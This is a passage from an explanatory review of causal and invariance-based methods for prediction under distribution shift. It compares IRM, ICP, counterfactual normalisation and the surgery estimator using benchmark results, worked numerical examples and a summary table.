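Koh and colleagues chose settings for every method on separate validation environments, such as photographs from a third group of cameras. This worked at least as well as using held-out training data. In DomainBed, choosing settings by leaving out one environment had done worse than using held-out training data, perhaps because DomainBed has few environments and they differ greatly. IRM did badly in WILDS even when the validation environments resembled the test ones, so poor selection of settings can't be the only reason for its weak results.

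### Can these benchmarks show a benefit?

Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks are unsuitable for testing whether training for invariance helps. A benchmark can show the benefit of removing an unstable feature only if relying on that feature does real harm in the test environment. If it does, the models that are most accurate in the training environments should not also tend to be the most accurate in the test environment. But on most of the benchmarks they examined, the two accuracies rise together.

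Suppose a model trained on Colored MNIST follows colour on a fraction q of the images and shape on the rest. Shape is right 75% of the time in both the training and test data, while colour is right 85% of the time in the pooled training data and c% of the time in the test environment. The model's accuracy is then 75 + 10q per cent in training and 75 + (c − 75)q per cent at test.

With c = 80, training and test accuracy both rise as the model relies more on colour, even though the relation between colour and label has changed. Relying on colour reduces test accuracy only if c is below 75. With c = 10, a model that always follows colour has the highest training accuracy, 85%, and the lowest test accuracy, 10%.

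The choice of training environments also matters. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. When colour matched the label 70% of the time in the new environment, the standard methods still did much worse in their worst environment than in a typical one. But most of this difference disappeared when colour usually did not match the label there, as in the original reversed environment.

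This agrees with a simple calculation. If the reversed environment is hidden, colour predicts the label correctly in 80% of the training images in the first case, which is still more often than shape does. In the second case it does so in only about 63%, which is less often than shape. A benchmark that trains on reversed environments therefore leaves little for IRM to improve.

Averaging over test environments can also hide a failure. DomainBed reports the mean accuracy over the three hidden environments of Colored MNIST. A model that scores 73% in two of them and 10% in the third averages 52%, which is ERM's score.

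The DomainBed paper notes that in all of its data sets except Colored MNIST, the environment changes which images occur but probably not which label an image should have. This is close to covariate shift, where the theory described earlier gives IRM no clear advantage. WILDS selected data sets on which ERM performs worse in new environments, but this can happen because the inputs are unfamiliar, even when no shortcut reverses.

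If this argument is right, ERM could win these comparisons even if IRM removes shortcuts successfully, but IRM wouldn't necessarily win on a better benchmark. Colored MNIST includes a reversed shortcut, yet DomainBed's IRM models beat ERM there by only about two points at best with settings chosen without the test environment. And if most shifts in practice resemble the ones in these benchmarks, ERM is usually the better choice.

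### Causal features in tabular data

Image benchmarks don't show which inputs are causes. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) therefore uses 16 tabular prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and education, where each column has a meaning. For each task, it compares predictors based on inputs that clearly influence the target, a wider set of inputs that arguably do, and all inputs.

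In every task, predictors that used all inputs were more accurate than those that used only causes, both in the training environment and in new ones. The causal predictors also lost at least as much accuracy in new environments as the predictors that used all inputs. Methods designed for invariance did no better than ordinary predictors trained on the causal inputs.

The researchers' conclusion held up in checks for wrongly classified inputs. A more serious possibility is that the data omit some important causes or measure them badly, which reclassifying the available inputs would not fix.

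The running example shows how poor measurement can produce the same pattern. Suppose the analyst sees W, which is X1 plus measurement noise with variance 1, instead of X1. The table gives the expected squared error of two predictors fitted in environment A.

| Inputs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| W and X2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.68 |

In environment B, the predictor that uses both W and X2, an effect of Y, has a lower error and loses less accuracy than the one that uses only W. The best coefficient on W rises from 1/2 in A to 4/5 in B, because measurement noise matters less when X1 varies more. A badly measured cause is therefore an unstable feature. X2 makes up for some of the information lost in W, and the mechanism that produces X2 stays the same in B. That mechanism changes in C, where the predictor using only W does slightly better.

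This explanation fits Nastl and Hardt's results, but so does the explanation that their environments changed the effects of the target very little. To tell the two apart, researchers would need data with better-measured causes, or environments known to change the effects. Under either explanation, someone predicting from the available columns would have lost accuracy in all 16 tasks by discarding non-causal inputs.

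### Shortcuts in text

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) built two training environments in which a shortcut predicts the label with different strengths, and a test environment in which the shortcut's correlation with the label is reversed. Most benchmarks lack these conditions. The tasks were to judge whether book reviews were helpful, sort news articles into four topics, and tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions.

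The shortcuts arose in three ways:

- Label-generated: the researchers inserted a word associated with the label before common words such as "the" and "of". In the book reviews, for example, the inserted words were "moon" and "sun". The inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, and never in the test environment.
- Confounding: a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The link between this variable and the label stayed the same, but the word failed to match the variable 1% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other, and always in the test environment.
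- Selection: the researchers kept mostly examples that fitted a pattern, such as long descriptions of romances and short ones of thrillers. These made up 70% and 90% of the two training environments. The test environment contained only exceptions to the pattern.

The table gives test accuracy for ERM, followed by IRM.

| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
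| Label-generated | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM was better in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 points, but it lost 2 to 12 points on new data from the training environments. Its advantage tended to be larger when the shortcut's strength differed more between the two environments. When the environments were identical, IRM behaved like ERM.

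Making the labels noisier hurt ERM much more than IRM. For book reviews with a shortcut generated from the label, raising the label noise from zero to 25% reduced ERM's accuracy from 41% to 6%, while IRM's stayed at about 67%. The noise weakens the link between the review and its label but not the link between the shortcut and the label.

The results for confounding are less secure than they appear in the table. In the paper's search for a good λ, ERM had higher test accuracy than IRM under confounding for every data set, noise level and λ, which contradicts the accompanying claim that IRM consistently won. The search also used accuracy in the reversed condition to choose λ = 100 for the main experiments, so these experiments don't show that a user could find a suitable λ without data from that condition.

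Two further tests used more realistic shortcuts. In one, the task was to tell from a short biography which of two professions a person had, one mostly male and the other mostly female. The person's gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test environment. Across ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM.

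The gain from IRM varied widely. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than random guessing. With six professions, ERM alone reached 70.6% because other clues made the professions easier to tell apart. The link between gender and profession occurs naturally in these data, but the researchers set its strength and added 25% label noise to make models more likely to rely on gender.

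The other test put actors' names into film reviews. Morgan Freeman's name usually went with positive reviews and Adam Sandler's with negative ones. A misleading name reduced ERM's accuracy from 75.9% to 57.4%. With λ = 100, IRM's accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 67.1%, but its accuracy over all the test reviews was 70.4%, compared with 73.9% for ERM. With λ = 10, IRM's overall accuracy was 74.5%, slightly better than ERM's, but it relied more on the names than it did with λ = 100.

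The strongest penalty also overcorrected. Adding Adam Sandler's name to positive reviews made the IRM model about five points more accurate on them, so it had learned to treat the name as a sign of a good film. Averaging over positive and negative reviews partly hides this because errors in opposite directions cancel.

### Are the environments or the training to blame?

The text experiments support the view that IRM needs environments in which the shortcut varies. Grunenwald and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Dranker, He and Belinkov, in which models inferred whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were ordinary genres of text, but did better when the researchers built environments that differed in a known bias. ICP's success with yeast genes also came from environments in which experimenters had disturbed the inputs.

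IRM can do worse than ERM even with many environments, as it did in WILDS with 323 cameras and with 51 experimental batches. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) points out that recorded environments may differ very little in the respects that matter. Bird photographs from Portugal and Spain might contain much the same mixture of species and backgrounds, while photographs from Iceland might contain a different one. Environments can also be too small. OGB-MolPCBA has fewer than four molecules per scaffold on average, which is too few to reliably estimate the best final layer for each scaffold.

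Zhou and colleagues also found that accuracy in the worst group was higher when environments were more diverse. On Waterbirds, it rose from 74% in the low-diversity setting to 86% in the high-diversity setting for IRM, and from 68% to 84% for ERM. On celebrity photographs in which hair colour was linked to gender, it rose from 82% to 90% for IRM and from 76% to 89% for ERM. ERM therefore improved more than IRM on both datasets. However, the high-diversity setting also had a much weaker shortcut, which makes the task easier for any method, so these results can't show how much of the improvement came from diversity.

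Optimisation is clearly part of IRM's problem on Colored MNIST, where Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou found that IRM training moved away from a good solution even when it started there. Optimisation explains less on Camelyon17, where better starting features helped ERM as much as IRM.

The text experiments avoided much of this difficulty because they trained only one linear layer on top of a fixed language model, DistilBERT. Their good results are consistent with the idea that IRM works better when training is simple. But these experiments also had strong shortcuts, informative environments and a reversed test condition, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed. A direct test would train the whole network in the same environments.

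### Evidence on language models

DistilBERT has about 66 million parameters, far fewer than current large language models. Grunenwald and colleagues leave fully fine-tuned models to future work and warn that larger models may satisfy IRM's penalty without becoming more reliable. They also describe a 2022 study by Peyrard and colleagues that applied an invariance objective to language modelling itself. The objective's benefits were clearer in controlled experiments on removing bias than on broad, mixed text collections.

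Lopez-Paz (2026) makes a much more ambitious proposal in *Against All Likelihood*. Language models learn to produce probable text, but a falsehood can be probable because many people repeat it. Lopez-Paz argues that we should judge a statement's truth by whether it stays the same under relevant changes of circumstances, and sketches how one might test this while a language model is in use.

This is a philosophical argument and a proposed test, so it should not count as evidence that IRM or ICP improves large language models. The test also depends on choosing the right changes. A false claim that appears in news articles, textbooks and online discussions would look stable across all three, just as u1 + u2 looked stable across two environments in the earlier example.

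## How do these methods compare with counterfactual normalisation?

Unlike ICP and IRM, counterfactual normalisation needs data from only one environment, because the modeller states in advance what may change. Subbaswamy and Saria (2018) developed it in *Counterfactual Normalization* for medical models trained on one hospital's records and used at others. Their notation differs from that of ICP and IRM in that T is the target and Y is one of the inputs.

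### From a causal graph to a stable set of inputs

Suppose a hospital wants to screen patients for meningitis (T). Meningitis can lower blood pressure (Y), and so can beta blockers (C), which doctors prescribe for heart disease. Smoking (D) raises the risk of both meningitis and heart disease, but the hospital doesn't record who smokes. The causal graph has four arrows: D → T, D → C, T → Y and C → Y. The medical effects are the same everywhere, but hospitals differ in how often they prescribe beta blockers to smokers.

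Beta blockers (C) give information about meningitis (T) in two ways. Along the path C ← D → T, taking them is a sign of smoking (D), which is a risk factor for meningitis, and the strength of this link depends on the hospital's prescribing habits. Along C → Y ← T, they are another possible explanation for low blood pressure (Y), so low pressure is stronger evidence of meningitis in a patient who doesn't take them. An ordinary model that uses C and Y learns from both paths together, so its accuracy depends on the prescribing habits.

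Subbaswamy and Saria call a path to the target unstable if it runs through an unobserved variable or through the process that selects people into the training data. A variable is vulnerable if an unstable path connects it to the target and the other variables in the model don't block that path. The method has three steps:

1. Start with all the observed inputs. Check the unblocked paths from the target in order of length, and remove every input at the end of an unstable one. In the example, C goes first. With C out of the model, nothing blocks Y ← C ← D → T, so Y goes too and no inputs remain.
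2. Look for removed variables whose unstable paths all begin with an arrow from an observed cause. For each one, compute the value it would have had without those causes. Here this is the patient's blood pressure without beta blockers, written Y(C = ∅). Subbaswamy and Saria call this node-splitting, because the graph now contains both the adjusted and the measured blood pressure.
3. Go through the removed variables, taking effects before causes. Restore those with a stable path and no unstable one, add the adjusted versions from step 2, and leave out the rest.

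In the example, the final model predicts meningitis from the adjusted blood pressure alone. The adjusted blood pressure is linked to prescribing habits only through the measured blood pressure, where two arrows meet, so leaving the measured blood pressure out of the model blocks the path. Subbaswamy and Saria prove that the final set never contains a variable with an unblocked unstable path to the target.

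Step 2 needs an equation for Y. The method assumes that this equation is additive, meaning that Y is the sum of separate contributions from each cause. The modeller fits the equation to training data, where T is known, and subtracts the contribution of C. This also works for a new patient whose diagnosis is unknown. But if beta blockers lowered blood pressure more in patients with meningitis, the amount to subtract would depend on T, which is what the model is meant to predict.

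The adjustment fails for a variable if an unstable path begins with an arrow out of that variable, or with an arrow into it from an unobserved cause.

### Simulated hospitals and sepsis records

Subbaswamy and Saria simulated two hospitals with a slightly larger version of this problem. C was now a chronic condition linked to smoking, and they added an input, A, for the time since treatment. Given their settings, 64% of patients with the chronic condition had the target disease at the first hospital and 16% at the second. The treatment policy also differed. They trained logistic regressions on 1,600 patients from the first hospital and tested them at both.

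The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Inputs | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Y, A and C | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Adjusted Y | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Adjusted Y, plus Y, A and C | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The adjusted model kept its accuracy at the second hospital. Adding the vulnerable variables back improved its predictions slightly at the first hospital but worsened them at the second, so a stable input isn't enough if the model can still use unstable ones.

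The adjusted model also beat the ordinary one at the first hospital, which is surprising given that it had less information. It probably did better because Subbaswamy and Saria fitted the adjustment with the correct formula for how the treatment wears off, which a real modeller wouldn't know, while the ordinary model used the time since treatment as a plain linear input. When they added more and more random error to the adjusted values, the adjusted model eventually did worse at the second hospital than the model that also had the vulnerable variables.

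They then used records of 27,633 real patients, 388 of whom had sepsis with blood-clotting problems. They adjusted a measure of clotting by subtracting the estimated effects of five kinds of treatment, seven chronic conditions and age. They set aside a third of the patients as an unbiased test set. They used the rest for training, but first removed 90% of the treated patients without sepsis so that treatment became a misleading sign of sepsis.

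Because sepsis was rare, the AUPRC is the more informative score. It summarises the share of a model's alarms that are correct as the model catches more cases. Random guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of patients with sepsis, which was 2% in the biased data and 1.4% in the unbiased data.

| Model | Biased test data | Unbiased test data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Adjusted | 0.38 | 0.30 |
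| Adjusted, plus the measured clotting value and treatments | 0.45 | 0.24 |

The adjusted model was worse on data with the same bias as the training data and better on the unbiased data. Sepsis being rarer may explain some of the drop from the first column to the second, but it doesn't affect comparisons within a column. The models had nearly the same AUROC on the unbiased data, at 0.96 for the adjusted model and 0.95 for the other two.

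In both experiments, the researchers created the shift themselves and gave the method a graph that included it. The results show that the adjustment can work when the modeller has correctly anticipated the change, but they provide little evidence about how often experts do so.

### One problem for all three methods

A numerical version of the meningitis problem allows a direct comparison with ICP and IRM. Here w is the strength of the link between smoking and prescriptions, and all the other effects are 1 for simplicity:

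- D ← N(0, 1), which nobody records
- T ← D + N(0, 1)
- C ← wD + N(0, 1)
- Y ← T + C + N(0, 1)

In counterfactual normalisation, the modeller regresses Y on T and C, finds that the effect of C is 1, and uses Y − C, which equals T plus noise, as the adjusted variable. Its variance is 3 and its covariance with T is 2, so the best predictor of T is ⅔(Y − C). The expected squared error is 2 − 4/3 ≈ 0.667 for every w.

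Ordinary regression on C and Y, with training data from w = 2, gives (6/11)Y − (4/11)C. Its error at other values of w is

((5 − 2w)² + 65)/121

Ordinary regression has an error of 0.545 at w = 2 and 1.207 at w = −2. It is more accurate than ⅔(Y − C) for any w between about 0.52 and 4.48, so a modeller who is sure that w will stay in this range has no reason to adjust. But if w may take any value, including 0, no predictor has a lower worst-case error than ⅔(Y − C), because at w = 0, C is unrelated to T and even the best predictor from Y and C has an error of 0.667.

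Now suppose that ICP has unlimited data from two hospitals, with w = 1 and w = 2. T has variance 2 in both, so the empty set passes the test. The other sets fail because their coefficients change:

| Set | Coefficients at w = 1 | Coefficients at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| {C} | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| {Y} | 3/7 | 1/3 |
| {C, Y} | −2/5, 3/5 | −4/11, 6/11 |

ICP therefore reports no causes of T. This is correct, since neither C nor Y causes T, but always predicting the average of T has an error of 2. Adding Y − C to the list of inputs would not change ICP's output, because the empty set would still pass. The rule of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, which keeps the most accurate accepted set, would then choose Y − C.

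IRM can find the subtraction without help. Write a linear predictor as a·C + b·(Y − C). Half the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is then

a²(w² + 1) + 2abw + 3b² − aw − 2b

Four predictors make this zero at both w = 1 and w = 2:

| a | b | Error at w = 1 | Error at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| −0.116 | 0.673 | 0.769 | 0.884 |
| 0.376 | −0.065 | 1.753 | 1.376 |

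The second predictor, which is again ⅔(Y − C), has the lowest error in both hospitals. A third hospital with a different w would rule out the last two predictors, because when a is not zero, the expression is quadratic in w and equals zero for at most two values of w.

The match is exact only when the penalty is infinitely strong. For a large but finite λ, the IRMv1 solution keeps an extra weight of about 4.5/λ on C. IRM therefore uses data from two hospitals to find nearly the same predictor that counterfactual normalisation finds using data from one hospital and a causal graph.

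### Stable, but not causal

The predictor ⅔(Y − C) is stable under any change in w, even though Y is an effect of T. As with the stable blanket, a stable predictor can use variables that aren't direct causes. In this example it can't use any direct causes, because the only one is hidden.

Its stability depends on the equation for Y staying the same. The table gives its error after several changes to that equation, with w = 2. A predictor that always outputs the average of T has an error of 2 in every row.

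| Change to the equation for Y | Error of ⅔(Y − C) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| Y is 2 higher in every case | 2.44 |
| T no longer affects Y | 2.44 |
| C no longer affects Y | 3.78 |
| T lowers Y by as much as it used to raise it | 6.00 |

A badly calibrated blood-pressure monitor could cause the first kind of change, and a new drug that works differently could cause the one in the fourth row. After any of these changes, ICP predicts better because it uses neither input. Counterfactual normalisation can guard against such changes only if the modeller marks the arrows into Y as unstable, and IRM can do so only if its training data include a hospital where the equation for Y differs.

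A change in the hidden variable D can also increase the error. If the variance of D rises from 1 to 9, the error of ⅔(Y − C) rises from 0.67 to 1.56, though refitting the coefficient would reduce it to 0.91. Subbaswamy and Saria want to protect against shifts in the distribution of hidden variables, among others. Blocking unstable paths doesn't protect against such a shift when the hidden variable is a cause of the target T, because the distribution of T also changes.

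### The surgery estimator

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, proposed a method that doesn't need additive equations. The modeller again draws a causal graph, and marks the variables whose mechanisms may change. The surgery estimator then predicts the target as if someone had set those variables by hand to the values they actually had. In the graph, this cuts every arrow into them. For the meningitis example, the result is

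P(T | Y, do(C)) ∝ P(T) · P(Y | T, C)

where do(C) means that C is set by intervention. The formula contains no term for how doctors prescribe beta blockers. Both of the terms that remain can come from one hospital's records, and the modeller can fit them with any kind of model. In the numerical example, the average of T under this distribution is ⅔(Y − C), so the surgery estimator agrees with counterfactual normalisation and IRM.

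Hidden variables sometimes make it impossible to compute the effect of an intervention from observational data. The method therefore tries every subset of the remaining inputs, uses a known algorithm to check which of the resulting formulas can be computed from the data, and keeps the one among those that predicts best on held-out data. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the method returns only stable predictors, and that if it returns none, no stable predictor of this kind exists. They also prove that it finds a stable predictor whenever some set of inputs is stable, and in some cases where no set is.

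One such case is a change in the mechanism of the target, because no choice of inputs gives a predictor that is stable under that change. The surgery estimator then drops P(T) and uses only P(Y | T, C). In the numerical example, the prediction becomes Y − C, whose error is 1 whatever the distribution of T. This is worse than the 0.667 achieved by keeping P(T) when T behaves as it did in training, but better than keeping P(T) once the variance of T exceeds 5 (if its mean stays at zero).

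They ran 500 simulations on a graph with the same shape as the meningitis example. The method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues should have selected no inputs, because only the empty set is stable, but it selected all of them in 70% of the runs. The surgery estimator, which was given the true graph, was consistently stable.

The surgery estimator had mixed results on real data. The researchers drew a plausible graph for the Washington bicycle rental data and tested each method on one season at a time in each of two years. The surgery estimator had the lowest error in three of the eight tests, but its squared error averaged 34.7 over all eight, compared with 33.9 for ordinary regression, 33.5 for anchor regression and 38.3 for the method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues. The true graph is unknown, so a wrong arrow may explain the result, or the seasons may not differ enough for full stability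 to improve accuracy.

### Three ways to cut an unstable arrow

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, place these methods in one scheme. They mark each arrow that may change as unstable. A predictor is stable if no unblocked path from its inputs to the target contains an unstable arrow, and if the mechanism that generates the target is stable. The second condition excludes the change in D described above, if we count hidden causes as part of that mechanism.

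Methods differ in how precisely they remove the unstable arrows:

- Selecting inputs, as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues do, removes an arrow only by giving up whole variables, and often loses stable information with them.
- Intervening on a variable, as the surgery estimator does, removes all the arrows into it.
- Computing a counterfactual, as counterfactual normalisation does, can remove a single arrow.

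The extra precision matters when a variable has both stable and unstable links to the target. Suppose the target's effect on X varies between hospitals, while a hidden variable creates a stable link between X and the target. Intervening on X discards both links, whereas a counterfactual version of X could keep the stable one.

The more precise methods are harder to use and to check. A modeller can always fit a model on selected inputs, but hidden variables may make it impossible to compute the effect of an intervention. Counterfactuals also require assumptions about the form of the equations, and experiments generally cannot confirm every counterfactual claim.

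Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that when the loss has an upper limit, a counterfactual predictor achieves the lowest worst-case loss over all changes to a marked mechanism, and that the surgery estimator does not always do so. They compared the two at predicting sepsis using data from 278,947 emergency visits, where the unstable mechanism was the doctors' decision to order a blood test. They simulated 100 hospitals with different ordering habits by reweighting the patients in the test set.

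Measured by the squared error of the predicted probabilities, the counterfactual predictor's worst case was slightly better than that of any other method. Measured by the log loss, which has no upper limit, it did worse than the surgery estimator. The paper concludes that the surgery estimator may be preferable on average for these data.

An earlier version of the paper, *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019), shows more clearly how much accuracy is lost in exchange for stability. In linear models with normal noise, a stable predictor has the same error in every environment, as ⅔(Y − C) does for every w. On the bicycle data, a random forest that used only humidity and wind speed, the two inputs a statistical test had found stable, had an average squared error of 58 in new seasons. A random forest that used all the inputs averaged 51, but its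 errors spanned a range of 105, compared with 35 for the stable model.

### What does the graph add, and what if it is wrong?

With a graph, a modeller can list the changes under which a predictor should stay accurate. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria argue that IRM doesn't allow this, because it doesn't identify which mechanisms differed between the training environments. A hospital that buys new X-ray machines, for example, can't tell from an IRM model's training whether the model will stay accurate on the new images. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria suggest testing a trained IRM model by reweighting the test data to imitate a specific change and checking whether the model's predicted probabilities remain accurate.

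The guarantee depends on the graph being correct. In *I-SPEC*, Subbaswamy and Saria (2020) describe the assumption of a fully known graph as the drawback of graph-based methods. A missing arrow can hide an unstable path, and the training data may not reveal the error. In the meningitis example, the graph links every pair of observed variables, directly or through D, so it implies no independence that the data could contradict.

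When experts can't draw the whole graph, an algorithm can use independence tests to find the graphs that fit the data, and there are usually several. The modeller can then look for a predictor that is stable under all of them, which is safer than picking one graph but may leave fewer usable inputs.

### Choosing a method

| | ICP | IRM | Counterfactual normalisation | Surgery estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
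| Data | Measured variables from several environments | Any inputs, including images and text, from several environments | Measured variables from one environment | Measured variables from one environment |
| Knowledge required | The environment of each example | The environment of each example | A causal graph and the parts that may change | A causal graph and the parts that may change |
| Main assumptions | The equation for the target stays the same | Some learned features keep the same relation to the target, and the environments vary enough to reveal them | The graph is right and the equations used for adjustment are additive | The graph is right and the data determine the effect of the intervention |
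| Guarantee | A limit on the chance of naming a false cause | Invariance in new environments, proved mainly for linear models | No unblocked unstable path to the target | Stability under any change to the marked mechanisms |
| Signs of failure | No set passes, or the output is empty | Accuracy falls in a held-out environment, even if the penalty is low | The adjusted model does worse than the unadjusted one in a new environment | The search finds no usable formula, though a wrong graph may give no sign |

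ICP suits a researcher who wants to know what causes the target, has a modest number of measured variables, and would accept a result that identifies no causes. Its most important assumption is that no environment intervenes on the target, which Peters and colleagues note can be checked in many applications.

For a single table of data and a well-understood process, the graph-based methods are the better fit. The surgery estimator makes fewer assumptions about the equations, so it is sensible to try it first. If hidden variables prevent it from working, or cutting all the arrows into a variable would lose too much information, counterfactual normalisation is worth considering, provided its additive equations are believable.

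Only IRM applies directly to raw images and text, but its record on benchmarks is a reason to train an ERM model alongside it. *A Unified Causal View of Domain Invariant Representation Learning* warns that it is unclear which methods for learning invariant features, if any, will work for a particular real-world shift.

A modeller with both a graph and several environments can use one to check the other. In the numerical example, regressing T on Y − C gives a coefficient of 2/3 at w = 1 and at w = 2, as the graph implies. If C had stopped affecting Y at the second hospital, the coefficient there would be zero, and the modeller would know not to use the adjustment.
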